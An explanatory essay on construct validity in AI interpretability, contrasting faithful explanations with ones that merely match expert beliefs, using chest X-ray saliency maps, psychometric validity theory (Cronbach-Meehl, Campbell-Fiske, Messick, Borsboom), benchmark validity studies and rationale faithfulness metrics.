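# Construct validity in interpretability research: telling faithful explanations from explanations that match expert beliefs

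## What interpretability methods claim, and how a convincing explanation can be wrong

Interpretability research, often called explainable AI, develops methods for showing people why an AI model produced a given output. These methods are needed because most current models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. An interpretability method turns some part of the network into something a person can inspect, such as a coloured picture or a few marked words. Whether the result describes the model is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological measurement for how well a measure reflects the property it is supposed to measure. Subject-matter experts who judge an explanation can approve of it just because it matches what they already believe the right reasons are.

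### A heat map over the lung

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. For each flagged image, software draws a heat map, with warm colours over the areas that supposedly raised the pneumonia score. On one X-ray, the warm colours cover part of the lower right lung, where a radiologist also sees a cloudy patch. The radiologist approves of the map and trusts the network a little more.

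That trust makes sense only if a network with bad reasons would have produced a different picture. Networks with bad reasons are easy to come by. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained classifiers on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at a single lung, therefore gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

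Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. The network had evidently learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia. A separate network, trained only to identify the hospital, got 99.95% of the NIH images right, and its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. This shows that the information was available to the pneumonia network, but doesn't prove that the network used the token.

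Now let the network in the example rely on such a token. Could the heat still fall on the lung? With Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods for drawing these maps, it could. Late in an image network sit "feature maps", coarse grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern is present at each location. Grad-CAM works out how much the score would change with the value at each location, averages those sensitivities over the whole grid, and multiplies the entire feature map by that single average. It then adds up the results for all the feature maps. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that the averaging step can put heat on places the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies location by location instead. A toy case with one feature map and two locations is enough to show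 the difference:

| Location | Feature value | Weight in the score | Contribution to the score | Grad-CAM heat | HiResCAM heat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Token | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The whole score comes from the token. Grad-CAM averages the weights 0 and 3 to get 1.5, and its heatmap highlights the lung twice as strongly as the token.

This fault does not occur in networks that average each feature map over the image and then apply one final layer, because the weight is then the same at every location. Their maps can still mislead a radiologist, however. In the network that identified the hospital, Zech and colleagues found that, on average, about 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the hospital's equipment and image processing are apparently spread over most of the picture. A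 map could therefore correctly show that the network used the lung region without showing whether it used signs of disease or traces of the scanner. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) makes a similar point about a lung-scan classifier whose maps highlighted the nodules. The maps might satisfy clinicians, but they did not show which parts of a tumour the model had used.

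The logic fits in one line. The odds that the network relies on the lung, after the radiologist approves, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(approval | network relies on the lung) / P(approval | network relies on the marker).

The radiologist responds only to the heat map. If the method highlights the lung whether or not the model relies on it, the radiologist is equally likely to approve the map in both cases. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the approval is no evidence that the map is faithful, however skilled the radiologist is.

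How close the ratio comes to 1 in practice is an empirical question. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined Grad-CAM maps for findings that a standard X-ray network had flagged at three sites. Fewer than 3% of the maps were less concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread map would be, and this held for both correct and wrong flags. The study doesn't measure the ratio directly, because a wrong flag can still rest on a sound reason, such as a real shadow in the lung. But it does suggest that highlighting the chest is a very easy test for a map to pass.

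The choice of method can also determine what the radiologist sees. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps mostly marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. A finer-grained gradient method, applied to the same network, also marked heart-monitor wires, tubes and written annotations.

An expert's rejection of an explanation is probably more informative than an expert's approval. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) argues that a saliency map highlighting the lesion in a skin image is not yet enough to justify trusting the model, but that a map clearly highlighting something else could be a reason to ignore the prediction. This assumes that the method doesn't raise false alarms. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found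 that some methods do point to irrelevant cues in models that don't use them.

### Kinds of explanation

The radiologist's heat map is a saliency map, a picture that marks how much each part of an input supposedly mattered to the output. Many saliency methods use gradients, on the idea that an input feature is important if a small change in it causes a big change in the output (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*).

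A rationale explains a text model's answer by selecting the words or passages from the input that supposedly drove it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a fact-checking model whose rationale might be the words "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Sun notes that listing words separately leaves out how they relate, and the verdict may depend on the name in the claim matching the name in the evidence.

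Other methods examine a model's activations, the numbers its internal units produce while it processes an input. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite these activations as a few active "features" out of many thousands. Someone then reads the inputs on which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "mentions of hospitals". Labeling a feature this way implies both that the label fits and that the feature plays a part in what the model does.

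A circuit is a subset of a model's components that supposedly carries out a particular task. Madsen and colleagues, for example, mention a group of neurons responsible for copying content in a language model. Researchers usually support such a claim by disabling or replacing components and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

Language models can also state their reasons in words, either after an answer or in a "chain of thought" before it. These explanations are the easiest to read, but their fluency is a poor guide to how the model produced them. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built a chest X-ray system that first predicts a finding and then generates a sentence to justify it. The text generator learned from sentences in real radiology reports, so its justifications would tend to sound like a radiologist's regardless of what led the classifier to its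 finding.

### Explanation, method and metric

"Is this explanation valid?" can mean several things, so it helps to define three terms. An explanation is a single output, such as the heat map over one lung. A method is the procedure that produces explanations, such as Grad-CAM. A metric is a score for judging explanations. Usage varies. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) call computable qualities such as fidelity "properties" and keep "evaluation metric" for how well an explanation helps a user with a task.

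Validating the heat map means showing that the marked places raised this score on this X-ray. Success on one heat map is little evidence that the method works in general, because a procedure that always highlighted the lung would be right about every network that relies on the lung.

Validating the method requires showing that it gives accurate maps across a stated range of models and inputs. For example, Draelos and Carin prove that in networks ending in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM marks the locations that raised the score when it is applied to the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM has this guarantee only in the narrower group of networks that average before the fully connected layer.

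A metric needs evidence that it measures what it is used to measure. Chapagai and colleagues score a map by dividing the share of its heat in the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers. If the chest covers 60% of the image and holds 90% of the heat, the score is 1.5. An accurate map of the network that relies on the token might have only 20% of its heat in the chest, which would give a score of 0.33 on the same image. The score is a sensible measure of anatomical plausibility, which is what Chapagai and colleagues use it for. But anyone who used it to measure how accurately a map describes the model would rank a misleading map that highlights the chest far above the accurate one, and would do so consistently over thousands of images.

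### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use terms from earlier work to distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will be inaccurate somewhere. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues, however, that "faithfulness" names a common but incompletely specified relation between model and explanation.

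Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing plausible explanations with faithful ones. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that in this case "a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst-case scenario". The judge would at least have been wary of an explanation that looked absurd.

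An experiment by Kayser and colleagues gives some idea of the harm a convincing explanation can do. They had 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Written explanations led to significant over-reliance on the advice, and when the advice was wrong, explanations that expert radiologists had rated highly for medical correctness misled participants into agreeing with it. Kayser and colleagues distinguish medical correctness from both faithfulness and plausibility, so the result shows how a good-looking explanation affects its readers, but not whether the explanation is faithful.

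Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people, even experts, cannot judge faithfulness directly, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human-provided correct answers don't help either, since they bring in beliefs about what the model should do. This argument is a little too strong, because a person can know one fact about a model without understanding the rest. Adebayo and colleagues, for instance, knew that their model relied on a hospital tag in X-rays of hands because they had trained it to. They could check an explanation against that fact, but a radiologist who didn't know about the tag could only judge whether the explanation was plausible. *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (2023) describes the usual result of such judgments as confirmation bias, in which people assume that the feature they find important is the one the model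 used.

Neither plausibility nor faithfulness implies the other. The map over the lung, drawn for a network that relies on the token, is plausible but unfaithful. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) provides a real example of the opposite mismatch. Saliency maps for the paper's COVID-19 classifiers sometimes marked the lungs but frequently marked laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. When the researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. So the maps were faithful, at least about the markers, though any radiologist would have found them absurd. A radiologist who objected to them would be identifying a fault in the classifier, which the maps had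 correctly shown.

An explanation that helps its users isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

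We would expect experts to approve of explanations from a faithful method if the model had sensible reasons, but also of explanations from a method that marks whatever experts already look at. Measuring overlap with regions that radiologists have drawn by hand has the same weakness. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with tests of intelligence or anxiety, and they ask for two kinds of evidence: that different measures of the same property agree (convergent validity), and that a measure is not simply tracking some other property (discriminant validity). For interpretability, the other property to worry about is agreement with experts. Ruling it out requires evidence that would differ depending on whether a method described the model or reproduced expert beliefs.

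## Construct validity and the multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists can't directly observe most of what they study. For example, they can't check a student's score on an anxiety test against a direct measurement of the student's anxiety. A property that researchers have to infer from indicators is called a construct. For most neural networks, researchers have to infer an explanation's faithfulness in much the same way.

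### What gives a construct its meaning

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to validate a measure when there are no known correct values to compare it with. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations range from −1 to 1. They are positive when two sets of scores tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and 0 when the two have no linear relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would presumably sweat too.

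More findings can separate the two readings. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class, career aims or values, although we would expect a measure of academic ambition to do so. Together, these findings support the anxiety reading fairly well, though no single correlation would have been enough.

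Cronbach and Meehl call this a nomological network, a system of laws, often only statistical ones, that connect constructs to each other and to things people can observe. One such law might be that anxious people sweat more under threat. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and at least some of the laws must involve observable things. To validate a test, researchers derive predictions from the network and check them. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor check of the prediction, and researchers need further evidence to tell which.

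For the same reason, Cronbach and Meehl doubt that one number can usually express a test's validity, though they think researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose we define creativity as something independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variance the two tests share, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, we can tentatively say that at least 36% of the variation is relevant. The relevant share would then be between 36% and 84%.

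This arithmetic doesn't carry over neatly to faithfulness, because faithfulness and expert approval aren't defined as independent of each other. When a model's output depends on factors that experts consider sensible, they will tend to approve of a faithful explanation. So if a faithfulness metric correlated 0.80 with expert approval, we couldn't assume that the 64% of variance they share was all due to expert belief.

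Expert judgment can also be a reasonable place to start. Cronbach and Meehl point out that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. Later, when a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the test and asked what had distorted the teachers' judgment. Similarly, people first cared about the expansion of mercury because it roughly tracked what felt hot, and came to trust it over touch because it gave more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points. Researchers could perhaps start by checking interpretability metrics against expert judgment and later trust the metrics over the experts, but they would need evidence that doesn't depend on expert judgment, just as the regularity of melting points didn't depend on touch.

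Psychology itself often falls short of this standard. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Agreement and shared bias

The anxiety example relies heavily on agreement between measures. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that agreement is not enough. In their account, a test's scores depend on both the trait it is supposed to measure and the method used to measure it. Scores on two questionnaires might match because both measure the same trait, or because some people tick "agree" whatever the statement. In the second case, the match comes from method variance, which is variation in scores caused by the measurement procedure.

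An early example is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone influences every specific rating. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike reported a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voice quality. He could only say that this seemed unreasonably high. To show that the rating procedure was responsible, a researcher needs to measure several traits with several methods.

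Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend measuring at least two traits, using the same two or more methods for each, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix (MTMM). Suppose each student fills in questionnaires about their own anxiety and diligence, and a friend rates the student on both. The numbers below are invented.

| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Diligence, questionnaire | Anxiety, friend's rating | Diligence, friend's rating |
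| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety, questionnaire | (0.80) | | | |
| Diligence, questionnaire | 0.30 | (0.85) | | |
| Anxiety, friend's rating | **0.50** | 0.20 | (0.70) | |
| Diligence, friend's rating | 0.15 | **0.45** | 0.25 | (0.75) |

The table has four kinds of cell:

- Same trait, same method (in brackets). These are the reliabilities, which tell us how consistent a measure is when someone repeats it.
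- Same trait, different methods (in bold). Campbell and Fiske call these the validity diagonal.
- Different traits, same method (0.30 and 0.25). Their name for these is "heterotrait-monomethod".
- Different traits, different methods (0.20 and 0.15), or "heterotrait-heteromethod".

Campbell and Fiske give four rules for reading such a table:

1. The values on the validity diagonal should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
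2. Each of them should be higher than the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method.
3. A measure should correlate more with a different method's measure of the same trait than with the same method's measure of a different trait.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with each other whichever methods are involved.

Rule 1 tests convergent validity, and the other three test discriminant validity. The invented data pass the first three because the two bold values are well above zero (rule 1), higher than 0.20 and 0.15 (rule 2), and higher than 0.30 and 0.25 (rule 3). Rule 4 is a weak test with only two traits, because they form only one pair. With three traits, we could check whether the pair that correlates most on the questionnaires also correlates most in the friends' ratings.

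Rule 3 would fail for both questionnaires if the correlation between them were 0.60 instead of 0.30, as might happen if some students agree with every statement and so get high scores on both. Each questionnaire would then correlate more strongly with the other (0.60) than with friends' ratings of the same trait (0.50 for anxiety and 0.45 for diligence). Rules 1 and 2 would still hold, because the correlations between the questionnaires and the friends' ratings would not change, and rule 3 would still hold for the friends' ratings.

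A researcher who measured only anxiety would have seen the same 0.50 in both cases. One who used only questionnaires would have seen the 0.60 and might have concluded that anxiety makes students work harder.

Real data can look much worse than this. Campbell and Fiske reproduce results from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, in which classmates' ratings were one method and a word-association test was the other. Here are the four traits they show:

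| Trait | Reliability of classmates' ratings | Reliability of word-association test | Correlation between the two methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courtesy | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Honesty | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Poise | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| School drive | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Within the classmates' ratings, different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78. A child's honesty rating therefore predicted the same child's school drive rating well, but it was almost unrelated to the child's honesty score on the other test. Campbell and Fiske describe the result as "almost total invalidity". These were the four most valid of the eight traits in the study.

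A measure can also fail by correlating too strongly with a measure of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other. They generally correlated more strongly with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, even when the type of task was different. The test therefore did not distinguish social intelligence from mental alertness.

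Which part of a score is trait and which is method depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher measuring anxiety would treat a tendency to agree with every statement as a method effect, while one studying agreeableness in survey answers would treat it as the trait. Likewise, an explanation's appeal to radiologists is a method effect for someone measuring faithfulness, but the trait for someone studying what persuades doctors. An interpretability researcher could treat faithfulness and agreement with experts as two traits and score each in several ways.

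Passing the discriminant rules would rule out only the traits in the table. Campbell and Fiske compare ruling out every other trait to proving that some object does not exist, which is impossible. A researcher can show that a measure of A has little overlap with measures of B and C, but the measure might still reflect D. For example, a faithfulness metric that was unrelated to expert approval could still give higher scores to maps with small, tidy highlights.

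### Why reliability limits validity

Campbell and Fiske describe reliability and validity as regions of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. Agreement between the maps from two gradient-based saliency methods is probably nearer the reliability end.

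Low reliability makes validity hard to see. Suppose each score is a stable value plus random error. The reliability of a measure is then the share of the variation in its scores that comes from the stable values. Random errors in one measure have nothing to do with random errors in another, so they add nothing to what the two have in common, but they do make each set of scores more variable. As a result, the correlation we observe is smaller than the correlation between the stable values:

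observed correlation = correlation between stable values × √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xx and r_yy are the two reliabilities. Dividing both sides by the square root gives the correction for attenuation, where r_xy is the observed correlation:

corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

In the invented matrix, the two anxiety measures correlate 0.50 and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. Correcting for unreliability gives 0.50 / √(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.50 / √0.56, or about 0.67. Even if the questionnaire and the friends' ratings measured exactly the same thing, we would expect them to correlate only √0.56, or about 0.75.

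If two interpretability metrics have reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.50, their expected correlation can't exceed about 0.45. An observed correlation of 0.35 might then look like disagreement, even though most of the shortfall from 1 is due to noise. Without the reliabilities, researchers can't tell how much of the shortfall is noise.

High reliability doesn't make a measure valid, however. A method that highlighted the lung on every X-ray would be perfectly consistent, even if the model relied on something else. The "stable value" in the formula is whatever the procedure measures consistently, including its biases.

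The correction can therefore mislead when two measures share a bias, because it also enlarges the agreement that comes from the bias. If their random errors are also correlated, as they may be when the same person gives both ratings, the formula's main assumption is false and the result can be too high, even above 1.

In the schoolchildren's data, the word-association test was very unreliable, which explains some of its low correlations with the classmates' ratings. For school drive, correcting for unreliability raises the agreement between methods from 0.16 to about 0.28. But it also raises the correlation between classmates' ratings of honesty and of school drive from 0.78 to about 0.92, although this second figure may be inflated because the same classmates gave both ratings. The gap between the two correlations stays about as wide, so the method problem is as bad as before.

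Campbell and Fiske warn that unequal reliabilities can also distort comparisons within the matrix, since one noisy measure can make another seem dominated by its method. Marsh and colleagues (2026) have extended the guidelines to latent correlations, which a statistical model estimates while correcting for measurement error.

### Rival accounts of validity

Not everyone defines validity as fit to a network of correlations. Of the two best-known alternatives, one defines validity much more broadly, and the other reduces it to a single causal question.

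The psychologist Samuel Messick gives the broad account in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He argues that validity is a property of the interpretation of test scores and the actions people base on them, not of the tests themselves. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", but Messick goes further by bringing every kind of evidence under construct validity, including the social consequences of using the scores.

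On this account, a measure can go wrong in two main ways. It can leave out important parts of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation, or it can respond to things outside the construct, which is construct-irrelevant variance. A history exam written in very difficult prose has the second problem, because poor readers will get low marks however much history they know.

Messick distinguishes six aspects of validity, and someone who wanted to defend a faithfulness metric would have to deal with all of them or explain why one could be left out:

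- Content: do the test models and inputs cover the kinds of behaviour that people want explained?
- Substantive: do the scores come about through the process that the theory behind the metric describes?
- Structural: does the way the metric combines its parts into one score make sense, given what faithfulness is?
- Generalizability: do the scores mean the same thing for other models, inputs and tasks?
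- External: do the scores correlate with other measures in the way the theory predicts? Campbell and Fiske's matrix belongs here.
- Consequential: what happens when people act on the scores, for example when a hospital uses them to choose an explanation method?

For Messick, harmful consequences count against the validity of a use of scores only if the harm comes from a fault in the measurement. If doctors made worse decisions because a metric had favoured convincing but unfaithful maps, that would be evidence against the metric's validity. It would not be if their decisions got worse because a faithful map had exposed a useless model and the hospital had no replacement.

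In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a far simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Validity then does not depend on correlations with other attributes. They argue that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores.

This suggests testing a faithfulness metric by changing only how faithful an explanation is and seeing whether the score changes. One way is to keep the heat map and swap the model. Suppose a map highlights the lung while the network relies on the metal token. If we replace the network with one that relies on the lung, the same map becomes faithful. A score for how much of the heat falls on the chest would stay the same, because it depends only on the map and the outline of the chest. On the causal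 account, the score therefore fails as a measure of faithfulness, even if it correlated well with faithfulness across a set of models that mostly relied on sensible features.

A researcher using Cronbach and Meehl's account could reach the same verdict, but it would take more steps. They would first have to write down what should follow if an explanation is faithful. For instance, covering the marked places should usually change the output more than covering other places, and two explanations that describe the model equally well should get similar scores, however differently experts rate them. Then they would check whether the metric behaved as predicted. But a metric can fit quite a few predictions for the wrong reason.

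The causal account also has the drawback of requiring the attribute to exist. This is hard to establish for human traits, and researchers can't change a person's anxiety and nothing else. Interpretability researchers can at least retrain or edit a model, but they still need to say what they are varying when they vary faithfulness, and it could turn out to be several things.

For the narrow task of telling faithfulness from plausibility, the causal check seems the most useful of the three because it tests the difference directly, whereas a metric can show good correlations and still confuse the two. Messick's questions matter more later, when someone wants to apply a metric to a new model or use it to choose which explanations doctors see.

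### Nomological networks for AI benchmarks

AI researchers have so far applied these ideas mainly to benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks used to compare models. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the same three accounts of validity as applied to benchmarks that supposedly measure capabilities such as reasoning in large language models (LLMs).

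Freiesleben rejects the causal account for this purpose because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Interpretability research might one day settle this by finding the parts of a model that produce the behaviour, but Freiesleben thinks its successes so far concern things that are too narrow, such as a particular landmark or addition. Freiesleben also objects that Messick's approach gives plenty of guidance about what people may infer from a score but little about what the construct is.

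That leaves Cronbach and Meehl. Freiesleben proposes that researchers build the network before the benchmark, in four steps:

1. State which tasks make up the capability and how it should relate to other capabilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check, among other things, that independently made benchmarks for the same task agree.
3. Combine the task scores into a capability score and see whether its correlations with other capabilities come out as expected.
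4. Where they don't, revise either the benchmarks or the network.

For reasoning, Freiesleben takes the network from a well-supported theory of human cognitive abilities. The theory treats reasoning as a combination of narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory, and in Freiesleben's simplified example they should be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If language models scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature, but accepts that the theory might be wrong for language models.

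Borsboom has objected that psychology's nomological networks are rarely rich enough to determine what a term means. Freiesleben replies that this is mostly a practical limit, because it is hard to give the same people many tests. Running another hundred benchmarks on the same language model is much easier.

The reply is reasonable, but choosing a human theory creates a problem for interpretability. Freiesleben wants "reasoning" to mean roughly what people take it to mean, because users will read the word that way. Researchers assessing faithfulness, however, need to guard against human expectations. If a nomological network included the assumption that good models attend to what experts attend to, researchers using it would accept plausible explanations as faithful.

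### What happened with 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of existing benchmarks. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning and 39 for safety concepts such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems, then analysed the other 48.

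They could not build a proper Campbell-Fiske matrix. That requires measuring every concept with every method, and benchmark designers don't coordinate to do this. Many designers also don't define precisely what they mean to measure. And there was no validated benchmark to compare the rest with, so a poor correlation between two reasoning benchmarks might mean that either was faulty or that their designers meant different things by "reasoning".

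Desai and colleagues therefore adapted the rules to groups of benchmarks. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same concept label, ranked the models on each benchmark and correlated the rankings for every pair. They replaced rule 1 with a test of whether benchmarks with the same label agreed strongly, and rule 2 with a test of whether they agreed more than benchmarks with different labels did. They could test for method effects only within smaller sets of benchmarks where concepts and formats overlapped. They use the terms "convergence" and "discrimination" instead of convergent and discriminant validity to mark the difference from the original tests.

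Convergence was weak for several safety concepts. Benchmarks that shared the label refusal, safety detection or bias often had near-zero or negative correlations with each other, so a model that ranked well on one bias benchmark could rank badly on another.

The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. They agreed with each other, but those with different labels often agreed as much as those with the same label. Desai and colleagues also checked this on individual answers by testing whether two abilities predicted a model's answers on a pair of benchmarks better than a single ability did. Using two abilities instead of one improved the AUC by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The reasoning benchmarks therefore differed slightly more from each other than from the knowledge benchmarks.

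Reasoning and knowledge scores may correlate highly because some models are better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general ability from their analysis. Psychologists expect human abilities to correlate for a similar reason, so the high correlations alone don't show that the two labels are invalid. But the same-label correlations were no higher, which leaves little reason to treat the labels as separate measurements.

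Refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests) came out as clearly separate, with an improvement of 0.062 from assuming two abilities rather than one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do badly on the other, as we would expect if both measured a single tendency towards caution but scored it in opposite directions. A shared-ability model can't represent an inverse relation like this unless researchers first reverse one set of scores.

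The method effects are most relevant to interpretability. On tests of bias, a model's ranking for gender bias resembled its ranking for racial bias on the same benchmark more than its ranking for gender bias on a different benchmark. This violates rule 3, as the invented questionnaires did. Desai and colleagues also compared the influence of concept and score format (multiple choice, free text that had to match an answer exactly, or free text graded by another language model). A shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and a shared concept no longer predicted higher agreement.

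Correlations of this sort can also reveal problems with a particular benchmark. BBQ, a popular benchmark for social bias, includes questions like who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings on BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is a problem because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

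The weak agreement among safety benchmarks is harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues don't take it as proof of bad design, since a concept like bias may cover several properties that need not correlate. Campbell and Fiske also recognized that when two methods fail to agree, it may be that neither measures the trait, that only one does, or that the trait is not a single thing.

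## Whether faithfulness is one thing that can be measured

We should expect two faithfulness metrics to agree only if they measure the same property, and researchers rarely define that property. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences. According to the model's answers, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined any goal for their explanations. These figures are rough, since the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

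### Opposite verdicts on the same rationale

Most faithfulness metrics change the input and record what happens to the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two metrics of this kind for rationales. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction on input x, and let R be the rationale. Then:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

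Somewhat confusingly, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means the model makes nearly the same prediction from the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction weakens when the rationale is removed, so a higher score is better.

Suppose a film review contains the words "superb" and "moving", and two models classify it as positive. The first model would do so if the review contained either word, but the second requires both. Someone offers "superb" as the rationale for both classifications.

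| Model | Score with both words | Score with one word | Sufficiency of "superb" | Comprehensiveness of "superb" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs either word | 1 | 1 | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) |
| Needs both words | 1 | 0 | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) |

Both metrics' results are correct. In the first model, "superb" is enough for a positive prediction, and deleting it changes nothing because "moving" is still there. We could avoid the conflict by giving both words as the rationale, which gets the best possible score on both metrics for both models. But then the explanation and its scores would be the same for two models that work differently.

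The same ambiguity affects human annotators. DeYoung and colleagues note that the human rationales in their datasets generally include enough evidence to justify the answer, but not necessarily all the relevant evidence. For some datasets, they had to collect new annotations that included all of it.

Many methods give each feature a number instead of selecting a few words. For these attributions, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric called infidelity:

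infidelity = average over perturbations I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is the amount subtracted from each feature. φ·I is the fall in the score that the attributions predict, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better.

The result depends heavily on which perturbations the researcher chooses. In the film example, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that isn't, these attributions have the lowest infidelity:

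| Words deleted | Model that needs either word | Model that needs both words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Both together | Any two numbers that add up to 1 | Any two numbers that add up to 1 |
| "Superb", "moving" or both, equally often | 1/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 and 2/3 |

In the last row, even the best attributions have an infidelity of 1/9, because no two numbers can predict all three changes correctly.

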